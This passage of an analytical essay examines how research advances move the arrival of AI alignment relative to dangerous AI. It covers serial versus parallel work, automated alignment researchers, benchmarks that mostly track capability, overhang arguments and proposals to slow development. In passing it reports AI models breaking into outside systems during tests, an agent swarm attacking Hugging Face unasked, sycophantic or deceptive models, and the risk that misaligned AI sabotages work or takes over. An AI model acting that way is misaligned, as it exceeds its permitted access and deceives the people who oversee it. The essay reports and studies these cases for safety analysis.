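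If dangerous AI is 26 years away, alignment arrives a year before it. Suppose an advance completes all 900 person-years of parallel work at once but brings dangerous AI two years closer. Dangerous AI then arrives in 24 years, while the chains still take 25, so alignment comes a year too late. The advance did 90% of the alignment work and used up less than 8% of the remaining time, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. It still didn't bring alignment any sooner, because the finish date depended on the chains.

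The model gives a simple rule:

time to alignment = the longer of *L* and *P*/*w*

Here *L* is the length of the longest serial chain in years, *P* is the parallel work in person-years, and *w* is the number of useful person-years the workforce puts into it each year. In the toy model, *L* is 25 and *P* is 900, so the parallel work finishes last only if *w* is below 36.

| Workforce output (*w*) | What the advance does | Time to alignment before | After | Alignment shift |
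|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Completes half the parallel work | 25 years | 25 years | 0 |
| 180 | Shortens one chain by 3 years | 25 years | 25 years | 0 |
| 180 | Shortens all four chains by 3 years | 25 years | 22 years | 3 years |
| 30 | Completes 60 person-years of parallel work | 30 years | 28 years | 2 years |
| 30 | Completes 300 person-years of parallel work | 30 years | 25 years | 5 years |

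The last advance saves ten years of parallel work, but alignment arrives only five years sooner because the chains then become the bottleneck. Some people favor theoretical research because it is serial, and the second row is a problem for their argument. Shortening one chain doesn't by itself bring alignment any sooner if three others are just as long, though it may help later if somebody shortens those too.

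Soares expected long chains because of how mathematics and physics have developed. He doubted that anyone could have produced something like Einstein's general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He also thought fields often advance by training a generation in slightly wrong ideas, which gives some of them enough technical skill to find better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it, and he considered even 25 years optimistic.

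In his view, work is easier to do in parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. Thousands of people could study the first artificial mind at the same time, but they couldn't all share the work of finding the right concepts for understanding it.

A commenter asked whether building AGI might also have a serial part. If it does, and that part finishes last, research that speeds up only the parallel capabilities work doesn't bring dangerous AI closer either. The commenter suspected that Soares saw little serial capabilities work left, since developers might reach AGI by scaling up existing methods. An estimator should still apply the same rule to both dates. Otherwise she may count every capabilities gain in full while dismissing most alignment gains as irrelevant to the bottleneck.

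### Whether alignment really has long chains

Another commenter noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics or theory, which are unusually serial. Engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve, even in principle. Once somebody works that out, many engineers could help implement it.

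The history of steam supports both sides. Engineers needed a new branch of physics, thermodynamics, to make steam engines safe, and its first two laws weren't established until the middle of the nineteenth century. But according to the April comparison, 75–88% of the work on steam safety remained in about 1870. Most of that was laborious testing and inspection, so the theory was finished before the rest of the work. The researcher expected AI safety to resemble nuclear or aviation safety, in which people add one precaution after another and fix problems as they find them. He allowed that AI safety might still need some missing piece of theory, as aviation needed aerodynamics.

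It can also be hard to know in advance which serial work is worth doing. For example, there might be ten possible theories of alignment, only one of them right, and each might take one team 25 years to develop. If the field would otherwise have tried them one after another, parallel experiments that ruled out the nine wrong theories in a year could save decades. Because parallel work can shorten serial work in this way, the two are less separable than the toy model suggests.

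Some serial work can't begin until there is a suitable system to study. A participant in the same discussion gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. People can't make sense of the patterns that small networks learn from images of handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those that larger networks learn from photographs. A more capable model may therefore let a chain of serial work start earlier. OpenAI's defenders made the same argument about early language models, and it has the same weakness here, because the better model may also bring dangerous AI closer.

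In a different reply, a commenter accepted that a complete theory of alignment would take decades, but doubted that people need one. They might instead develop rough practical methods that work for AI up to about human level, then use the aligned AI to help align the next generation. He called this "alignment escape velocity". Researchers would have to stay ahead at every step, and he thought this would probably require developers to agree not to build systems stronger than they knew how to align.

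Soares's defenders said they weren't asking for perfection. They thought nearly all the difficulty lay in finding any method that gives people a significant chance of surviving, and that making the risk low after that would take only slightly more effort. If they're right, accepting a lower standard saves little time. The disagreement is then about how well today's methods will work on stronger systems, which nobody can fully test in advance.

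AI assistance could also shorten a serial chain, which extra people cannot do. Suppose 15 of the 25 years are spent thinking and 10 are spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would cut the chain to 11.5 years. No matter how fast the AI thinks, the experiments would still take 10 years.

### Which research AI speeds up first

AI will speed up capabilities research as well, so the order matters. A forecast from January 2026 asked when AI would make each of ten research areas ten times as fast. It didn't try to predict dates, only which areas would get there first. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked, how much progress depends on computing power, and how much creativity the work requires. He combined his own scores with those of several AI models, then took a weighted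 average:

| Research area | Category | Ease of speeding up with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Creating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Improving models after pretraining | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| Controlling possibly misaligned AI | Safety | 5.78 |
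| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Supervising AI that exceeds human ability | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and warned that the results were sensitive to his weights. The results depend most on the quality of feedback, and removing that factor reduces the gap from 1.24 points to 0.08. Capabilities research still scores higher on creativity, commercial incentives and the risk that a misaligned AI sabotages the work, but safety research makes up nearly all of that difference because it depends less on computing power. An advance that gives alignment researchers a reliable way to test their ideas could therefore do more to change the order than one that solves a particular problem.

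A critic of the forecast thought feedback on capabilities would get worse. Once AI can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new model is better may take more than a week. Developers would have to wait for the results or find a faster substitute. Alignment researchers already rely on substitutes, because nobody can safely give an AI enough power to take over and see what it does. Many of those substitutes are quick to run.

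Whether AI speeds up alignment research or capabilities research first could matter far more than most individual papers. Suppose each would take another 20 years at today's speed, and AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast after four years but takes six years to do the same for alignment research. Dangerous AI then arrives in 5.6 years and alignment in 7.4, which is 1.8 years too late. In this example, an advance that automates alignment research one month earlier brings alignment about 27 days closer. A paper that completes a month of today's alignment work brings it only three days closer, because AI would later have done that work ten times as fast.

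### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

By 2026, AI agents could do some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces a model's safety failures, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with minimal human intervention. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models could speed up alignment as much as they speed up the development of their successors.

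The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on several benchmarks and shared their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents weren't allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model.

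The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with people favored the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Still, on the seven problems that people tried, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full 48-hour run by five agents costs about $960, not counting the processors. At the $150 an hour that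 the study paid researchers, that would buy less than one working day.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging evidence that a model can help align a stronger one, though the stronger one was only two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and had already had some alignment training.

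By Soares's rule, this kind of automation increases *w*, the workforce's output on parallel work. If *w* in the toy model rises from 30 to 60, the parallel work takes 15 years instead of 30. But the chains still take 25 years, so alignment arrives only five years sooner, and raising *w* further would not make it arrive any earlier.

It is less clear whether AI can also do the serial work. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem is closer to that of controlling AI that is smarter than people, but the agents could still test each idea with an experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

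They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. This weakens the critic's argument that alignment research can keep relying on short tests.

An estimator should also avoid crediting this study with all future automated alignment work. *A3* came out five months earlier, and several groups have reasons to build similar agents. Under the constant-rate assumption used for capabilities, if others would have published an equally good system within six months and dangerous AI is two years away, only about 6% of the head start remains when dangerous AI arrives.

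### Separating safety gains from capability gains

A method can raise a safety score just by making a model more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise measuring its effect on both safety and general capability. Researchers can use a stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or an agent's score in Atari games.

The comparison needs a baseline, because ordinary progress also improves many safety scores. If researchers plot safety against capability for ordinary models, the slope of the line shows how much safety usually improves with each point of capability:

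gain beyond the trend = safety gain − slope × capability gain

For example, suppose ordinary models gain half a point of safety for each point of capability. If a method adds six points of safety and four of capability, the extra capability would usually bring two of those safety points. The estimator should use only the other four safety points as evidence for the alignment shift, and should include the four points of capability in the catastrophe shift.

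The trend can also show whether greater capability will eventually solve a problem without further safety research. In the anomaly-detection results, extending the line to perfect ImageNet accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88%, so any further improvement would have to come from methods that improve detection directly.

A capability check must be precise enough to detect changes that matter. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But with 200 to 300 questions in each test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points for the check to catch it. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

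A loss of capability doesn't bring dangerous AI closer, but it may stop developers from using the method, which reduces the alignment shift. The check tested only for losses. A 20% gain in effective compute, equivalent to about 25 days in the earlier example, adds only about 1.2 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To rule out a catastrophe shift of that size, a study would also need to test for gains and use much larger tests.

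### How many safety benchmarks measure capability

*Safetywashing* applied this idea to the benchmarks. Ren and his colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as each model's capability score.

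They then checked whether models with higher capability also did better on safety benchmarks. A rank correlation of 100% means that both scores put the models in the same order, zero means there is no consistent relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher was safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
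| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33% |
| TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
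| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −88% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, so TruthfulQA was about as closely related to general capability as two tests of the same school subject are to each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

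A benchmark's name was a poor guide to the result. Even two ways of scoring calibration produced opposite results. The Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

A high correlation suggests that the property will improve anyway as models get stronger. Research on it may still bring the improvement sooner, but general progress will probably catch up, so the alignment shift is small. A negative correlation suggests that the problem gets worse as models improve, which makes it a better target for research. But a low or negative correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

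These are correlations between models, so they don't show what a particular method does. Researchers could improve TruthfulQA scores without increasing capability, for instance by training a model to admit when it doesn't know something. They can check whether a method does this by applying it to a fixed model and testing the model before and after. Ren and his colleagues think norms of this kind are too weak, because people under pressure to improve a popular score will eventually use a stronger model. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but someone judging a single paper can still insist on the before-and-after comparison.

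The small number of models is another limitation. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 60% to 90%, so the strongest results are fairly secure. For a measured correlation of 40%, which Ren and his colleagues used as the upper limit for "low", the interval would run from about zero to 70%. Many of the models came from the same developers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

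Newer work shows how unstable such results can be. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 newer models on four benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The benchmark's main score correlated 76% with general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly accepted correlated only 16% with general knowledge, down from 85% when the researchers had tested just nine models.

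They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a better main score on R-Judge than five of the 21 models that produced valid results. In another comparison, two benchmarks had a correlation of 2% across 18 models but −64% across seven, which made them seem to conflict. When they picked seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative, so a small sample can easily suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist.

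*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared capability with jailbreak resistance in ten models and couldn't determine whether the two were related. The finding that many safety benchmarks correlate with capability is still a good reason to be suspicious of a higher score, but it is much weaker evidence about benchmarks the original study didn't test or models released since.

### Why a better score still doesn't give days

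The equal-progress method converts a gain in a safety score into time saved on that benchmark. For example, if the field improves its score by 10 points a year and a new method adds 5 points at once, the field is six months ahead. But it may be no closer to aligning dangerous AI, because the benchmark might measure a problem that would have been solved early anyway, or one that hardly matters.

The method works better for capabilities because a general gain lets developers skip some of the work they were going to do anyway. Alignment may require several separate solutions, and progress on one doesn't replace progress on another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety depends on who uses a system and in what context. The same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, so a score for the model alone can't show how safe it is.

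Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show how much work remains. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines", so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Closing 85% of the gap to a perfect score reduces failures to 15% of their previous level, which adds about 0.8 of a nine. If a model fails one time in ten and a dangerous system could be allowed to fail only one time in a million, researchers need five more nines. Assuming that each nine takes the same amount of work, closing 85% of the gap completes only about 16% of the job.

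The test may also miss the failures that matter most. After its models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at that behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests should help catch similar failures, but a new model may fail in a way nobody has thought to test.

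Formal models have the same problem, because their builders have to assume how quickly safety research reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sets some parameters so that its model matches a chosen target, and warns that this match does not validate its assumptions about danger or about the benefits of using more computing power for safety.

An estimator can still make a rough calculation if she puts each of these doubts into a separate factor:

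alignment shift ≈ time saved on the work × chance that this work finishes last × chance that the result applies to dangerous AI × persistence

Each probability should be estimated assuming that the earlier conditions hold and, for use with the density rule, that the two dates are close.

Suppose an automated researcher finds a training method that saves 100 person-years of parallel work. If the field will do 5,000 person-years of such work per year near the end, the method saves about seven days. Multiplying this by a 40% chance that parallel work finishes last, a 30% chance that the method works on dangerous AI, and a persistence of 25% gives an alignment shift of about five hours.

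A theoretical result might shorten the longest serial chain by 60 days. If there is a 60% chance that this chain finishes last, a 10% chance that the theory applies to dangerous AI, and a persistence of 50%, the shift is nearly two days. If the theory has only a 1% chance of applying, the shift falls to about four hours, slightly less than the training method's.

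## Valuing a year lost now against a year gained later

The differential weights every day equally. If an advance brings alignment five hours closer and dangerous AI three days closer, it reduces the margin by nearly three days, whether those days are lost this year or in the last months before dangerous AI arrives. Some researchers think time in those last months is worth far more than time now. If they are right, an advance that takes away time now but leaves more for later could do good on balance, even though it brings dangerous AI closer.

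### The overhang argument

Christiano argued for this view in a 2023 reply to Conjecture. His first premise was that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, which is why he put the pass-through at only one half. An early discovery also shrinks the overhang, the unused capability that somebody could suddenly exploit at a more dangerous stage.

His second premise was that a year close to dangerous AI is worth more for safety than a year now. Governments and companies spend more on safety when the risk looks immediate, and researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. He thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe would be.

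Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and an advance makes today's systems as capable as next year's would have been. If the pass-through is one half, dangerous AI arrives in nine and a half years. People lose a year with only today's systems to study, but they gain half a year with more advanced ones, because the time from that level of capability to dangerous AI grows from nine years to nine and a half.

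For a pass-through of *p*, each year skipped now gives back 1 − *p* years later. If a late year is worth *r* present years, then:

net value in present years = *r*(1 − *p*) − 1

The advance breaks even when *r* = 1/(1 − *p*):

| Pass-through (*p*) | Late year must be worth | Net value if a late year is worth 2 | Net value if a late year is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 present year | +1 | +9 |
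| 0.5 | 2 present years | 0 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 5 present years | −0.6 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 10 present years | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | No value is enough | −1 | −1 |

Christiano's own example is the second row of the table. The evidence on pass-through supports a range from one half to one. At one half, a late year would have to be worth twice as much as a present one, while at one, no value would be high enough. If pass-through rises as AI does more of the research, his argument is weaker in 2026 than when he made it.

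The formula also assumes that the regained time comes at the end, when it is worth most. If a lead shrinks gradually, much of the time is regained earlier. Suppose the value of a year to safety grows at a constant percentage rate until it is ten times as high after six years, when dangerous AI arrives. Over the same period, a one-year lead shrinks at a constant percentage rate to half a year. The regained half-year is then worth about 1.7 present years, compared with five if it all came at the end. The advance still has a net benefit, but a small one.

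For the same reason, the kind of overhang an advance removes matters. Christiano thought it was particularly unhelpful for progress to be slow only because nobody had thought of RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting. Developers can adopt such obvious ideas quickly once they want them, so leaving them undiscovered gains little time and allows a sudden jump later. A shortage of chip factories is different because nobody can fix it in a few weeks.

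### When faster progress stopped being good

Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Losing a year before then did little harm, because so few people were doing useful safety work. In his example, if GPT-3 had been built in 2010, developers would have used up the easy improvements and begun large training runs earlier. Progress would then have been slower at the more dangerous stage, and people would have had longer to respond.

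By 2023 he considered faster progress probably harmful on net, though less harmful than a plain count of lost days would suggest. He wasn't confident, because he thought it fairly likely that he would later decide good safety work hadn't really begun by 2023, which would mean faster progress that year was still beneficial. But he also recognized that speeding up progress in 2023 could do serious harm if dangerous AI was very close.

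Under the break-even formula, the verdict has to change at some point, because *r* falls toward one as dangerous AI approaches and the present year becomes one of the late years. In the final year, there is no more valuable time left to save for, so an advance with any pass-through above zero is a loss. People who expect dangerous AI in 2028 therefore can't use this argument to defend an advance made in late 2026, unless they think 2028 will be far more useful than 2027.

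### Objections to trading early years for late ones

Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Rohin Shah replied that this was Christiano's point, since the same discovery does both and so its harm comes with a benefit. Shah's logic was right, but it leaves open how large the benefit is, which depends on *p* and *r*.

Another researcher in the exchange said that removing an overhang would clearly be good only if somebody else would almost certainly remove it anyway and removing it early had no lasting effect on capabilities. The second condition would fail if, for example, the impressive results led people to spend more money, or if people used the better systems to find further improvements. Shah thought it strange to reject an action for having any bad effect, however large its good effects. The researcher then made the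 weaker claim that the benefit is usually much smaller than the harm. This may well be true, but neither side gave numbers.

Money is the most important of those lasting effects. Suppose the pass-through would be 0.5 with unchanged investment, but the advance attracts enough new money to bring dangerous AI another 0.3 years closer for each year of the jump. The total is then 0.8, and a late year has to be worth five present years, instead of two, to break even. If the new money brings dangerous AI 0.6 years closer instead, the total is 1.1, and people lose late time as well as early time. A product like ChatGPT can't avoid this problem, though a technical paper that few investors notice might.

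If the longest chain of serial alignment research takes 25 years, a late year is worth exactly as much to it as a present year, so the AI advance is harmful for any pass-through above zero. The exception is a chain that can't start until a more capable system exists. The early years are then worth nothing to it, and *r* could be very large, but the chain also has to fit into the time that remains.

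More time with advanced systems also means more exposure to them. Conjecture compared each advance made before alignment is solved to rolling a die, with the odds getting worse each time. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard starts at about 0.5% a month. At that rate, six more months add about 3 percentage points of risk, before accounting for anything researchers learn in that time. An estimator who values late years highly should subtract this added risk.

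### When safety needs the most time

Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax, the extra investment needed to make AI safe, varies with how capable the AI is. It could be small for today's systems, large for the first ones that match people, and small again once AI can do most of the safety work. It could instead keep rising if people can't check the work of systems much smarter than themselves.

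Here is an invented example with a peak at the third of four stages:

| Stage of AI | Months available | Months of safety work needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful assistants | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Capable research agents | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Human-level researchers | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Superhuman researchers | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose an advance takes two months off the first stage and adds one month to the third, a pass-through of one half. If researchers can't prepare early for later stages, the advance does no harm at the first stage, where they have 21 months to spare, and it cuts the shortfall at the third from 12 months to 11.

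The conclusion changes if enough early work carries over. Researchers have 27 spare months in the first two stages. If all that work counted later, they would have no shortfall, and losing two months would outweigh gaining one. If only a quarter counted, the two lost months would equal half a month lost at the third stage, and the advance would still be worth making. The loss and gain are equal when half the early work carries over. A researcher who thinks her current work will apply to dangerous systems therefore has less reason to welcome faster progress than one who thinks it will be obsolete.

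Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a reason to expect much early alignment research to become obsolete. Researchers who experiment on the wrong type of AI may learn little about the first superintelligent system, and they can be more confident that they are studying the right type as that system gets closer. But McAleese also expected diminishing returns once researchers have solved the easy problems, and he guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, which would make *r* about one.

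Bostrom expects the value of time to peak sharply just after somebody builds AGI. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he reasons that researchers will then have the real system to study, so safety will improve rapidly at first and then more slowly. He therefore favours a pause of weeks or months before deployment. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls developing AGI quickly and pausing late "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The plan is also risky because people lose the early time for certain, while the pause depends on what the leading developer later decides under pressure from rivals.

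Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, doubts that one pause at the right moment is the best model. In a 2026 essay he favours restraint at each new level of capability, with standards that developers must meet before continuing. This approach is suitable if nobody can predict the level at which the safety tax will peak, but some of the time would be spent at stages that turn out not to need it.

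### Speeding up only the capabilities that help alignment

If later time is valuable because AI can help with alignment by then, it might be possible to get that help sooner without speeding up everything else. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny propose making AI able to automate safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones, and they accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. They think AI would need to be good at messy conceptual questions as well as ordinary AI research. They also think it is safer to hand this work to a less capable system than to a more capable one.

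Wei Dai has suggested improving AI's strategic competence so that it might recognize that recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He acknowledges that the same competence would help a misaligned AI take over. A project housed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, aims to measure and improve reasoning about questions that have no answer key, such as those in philosophy. Its organizers expect this to help safety research more than capabilities research.

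A critic of these plans argues that alignment and capabilities research lack many of the same skills. Poor judgement and weak reasoning about unclear problems hold back both. Improving one skill also tends to improve others. Training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests, and chain-of-thought prompting looked like a harmless trick before it helped researchers develop reasoning models.

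The critic's other main objection is that people may be reluctant to hand alignment research to AI because they can't trust it to do the work honestly, rather than because it lacks skill. Current systems can be sycophantic or deceptive. Greater capability will probably supply the missing skills anyway. If trust is the main obstacle, it makes more sense to work on alignment directly.

A modified version of an earlier example shows how much these objections matter. If AI will make alignment research ten times as fast, automating that research 30 days sooner brings alignment 27 days closer. If the same work also automates capabilities research 30 days sooner, dangerous AI comes 27 days closer and the differential is zero. If it automates capabilities research only 10 days sooner, dangerous AI comes 9 days closer and the differential is 18 days. But the 27 days of alignment progress depend on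 people being able to trust the AI. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected differential in the second case is 27*q* − 9 days, which is positive only if *q* is above one third.

Some safety work gains nothing from better AI and loses those 9 days. The critic's examples are campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique, and developing ways to verify how companies use their computers. AI could help with campaigning, but laboratories would have the best models and the most computing power, and might use both to campaign against a pause.

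Supporters might answer that they are unlikely to add much to capabilities research, which already attracts billions of dollars. The critic finds this hard to reconcile with their claim that laboratories have neglected the skills supporters hope to improve. If those skills are neglected, easy to improve and useful for capabilities, a small group could speed up capabilities too. Supporters need good evidence that these skills don't overlap much with the ones that advance capabilities.

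The critic argues that other work looks equally promising and less risky, but doesn't claim to know that these plans would do harm. One example is making models less aware of when they are being tested, so that safety tests are more reliable. The critic would reconsider if somebody demonstrated a method that improved one narrow skill but didn't work for others. Philosophy is the most plausible candidate for such a skill, though a model that gets better at philosophy may get better at conceptual reasoning in general.

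### Amodei's extra year or two

The other way to get more late time is to slow down near the end. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment.

Two developments had convinced Amodei. AI had begun to advance much faster over the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

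He didn't think a slowdown would have been useful in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time from a slowdown to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models for longer.

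This is a stronger form of Christiano's second premise. If a year in 2023 was worth almost nothing to alignment, *r* was enormous, and nearly any advance made then was harmless unless its pass-through was close to one. That conclusion suits the head of a company that was building such models at the time. It also goes too far, since researchers had been developing RLHF since 2017 with much weaker systems. But it is easy to believe that researchers learn more from present models than they did from those of 2023, and this doesn't require the earlier years to have been worthless.

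Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that others could verify what the companies were doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

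In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and his figures are medians from that group's forecasting model, with wide uncertainty around them:

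| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The longer wait is estimated to gain only a few months, even on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also modeled a six-week delay to a pretraining run. Because other research continues in the meantime, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, about 6% of the length of the delay, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

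Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time alignment needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The illustrative curve for the margin, with a mean of minus 3 years and a standard deviation of 6, shows how he and Amodei could both be partly right. One extra year raises the chance that alignment comes first from 31% to 37%, and two raise it to 43%, which is more than any single paper could do. But reaching 95% would take about 13 extra years.

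thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build AI safely. Nor does Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Both answers affect what a year is worth. Someone who expects alignment to need only one more year should value that year highly and the ones after it very little.

A long slowdown may not hold. Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He uses an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. If algorithms instead improve 10-fold a year, as Ho now guesses, those times fall to one year and two years. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people and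 computers would be working on it, so the actual times would probably be longer. He thinks restrictions on computing power could prevent anyone from building catastrophic AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful that they could do so for decades.

He is also less pessimistic than many people about rivals cooperating. In his example, two countries each face a 50% risk of extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which the advantage of winning may not justify. The later years are therefore easier to secure when each country believes the other wants them.

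### Dangers that continue during a delay

A slowdown also leaves more time for other catastrophes, such as pandemics and wars, to happen before the arrival of aligned superintelligent AI, which might prevent them.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy published Nick Beckstead's simple model of this trade-off. He took his numbers from a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of that from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make those risks negligible. Under these assumptions, getting AI a year sooner would remove about 0.16 points of other risk. It would therefore lower the total risk unless it also raised the risk from AI by more than 0.16 points, which is about 3.3% of the original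 5 points.

He couldn't find a simple and reasonable way to model how much the risk from AI would rise. As an example, he supposed that 20 more years of safety research would cut that risk from 5% to 2.5%. Losing one of those years adds 0.125 percentage points, so bringing AI forward slightly reduces the total risk. If ten years of research were enough for the same cut, each lost year would add 0.25 percentage points, and bringing AI forward would increase the total risk.

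McAleese's guess that each year of research removes one percentage point from an initial risk of 50% leads to the opposite result. Delay then reduces total risk as long as all other risks add up to less than about 1% a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001% a year. The results differ mostly because a year of research removes eight times as many percentage points in McAleese's model as in Beckstead's example. It removes more because McAleese starts with a much larger risk from AI.

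Both models need care with what McAleese calls step risks, the one-off dangers of a new technology. A step risk depends on which technology comes first, unlike the risk of nuclear war, which grows with every year of waiting. Beckstead gives the example of advanced AI arriving in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a possible source of new weapons, in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2049 doesn't reduce the danger from that manufacturing, because AI was already going to arrive first, but delaying AI until 2061 could increase it a great deal. Beckstead's even spread of 0.16 points a year doesn't account for the order of arrival.

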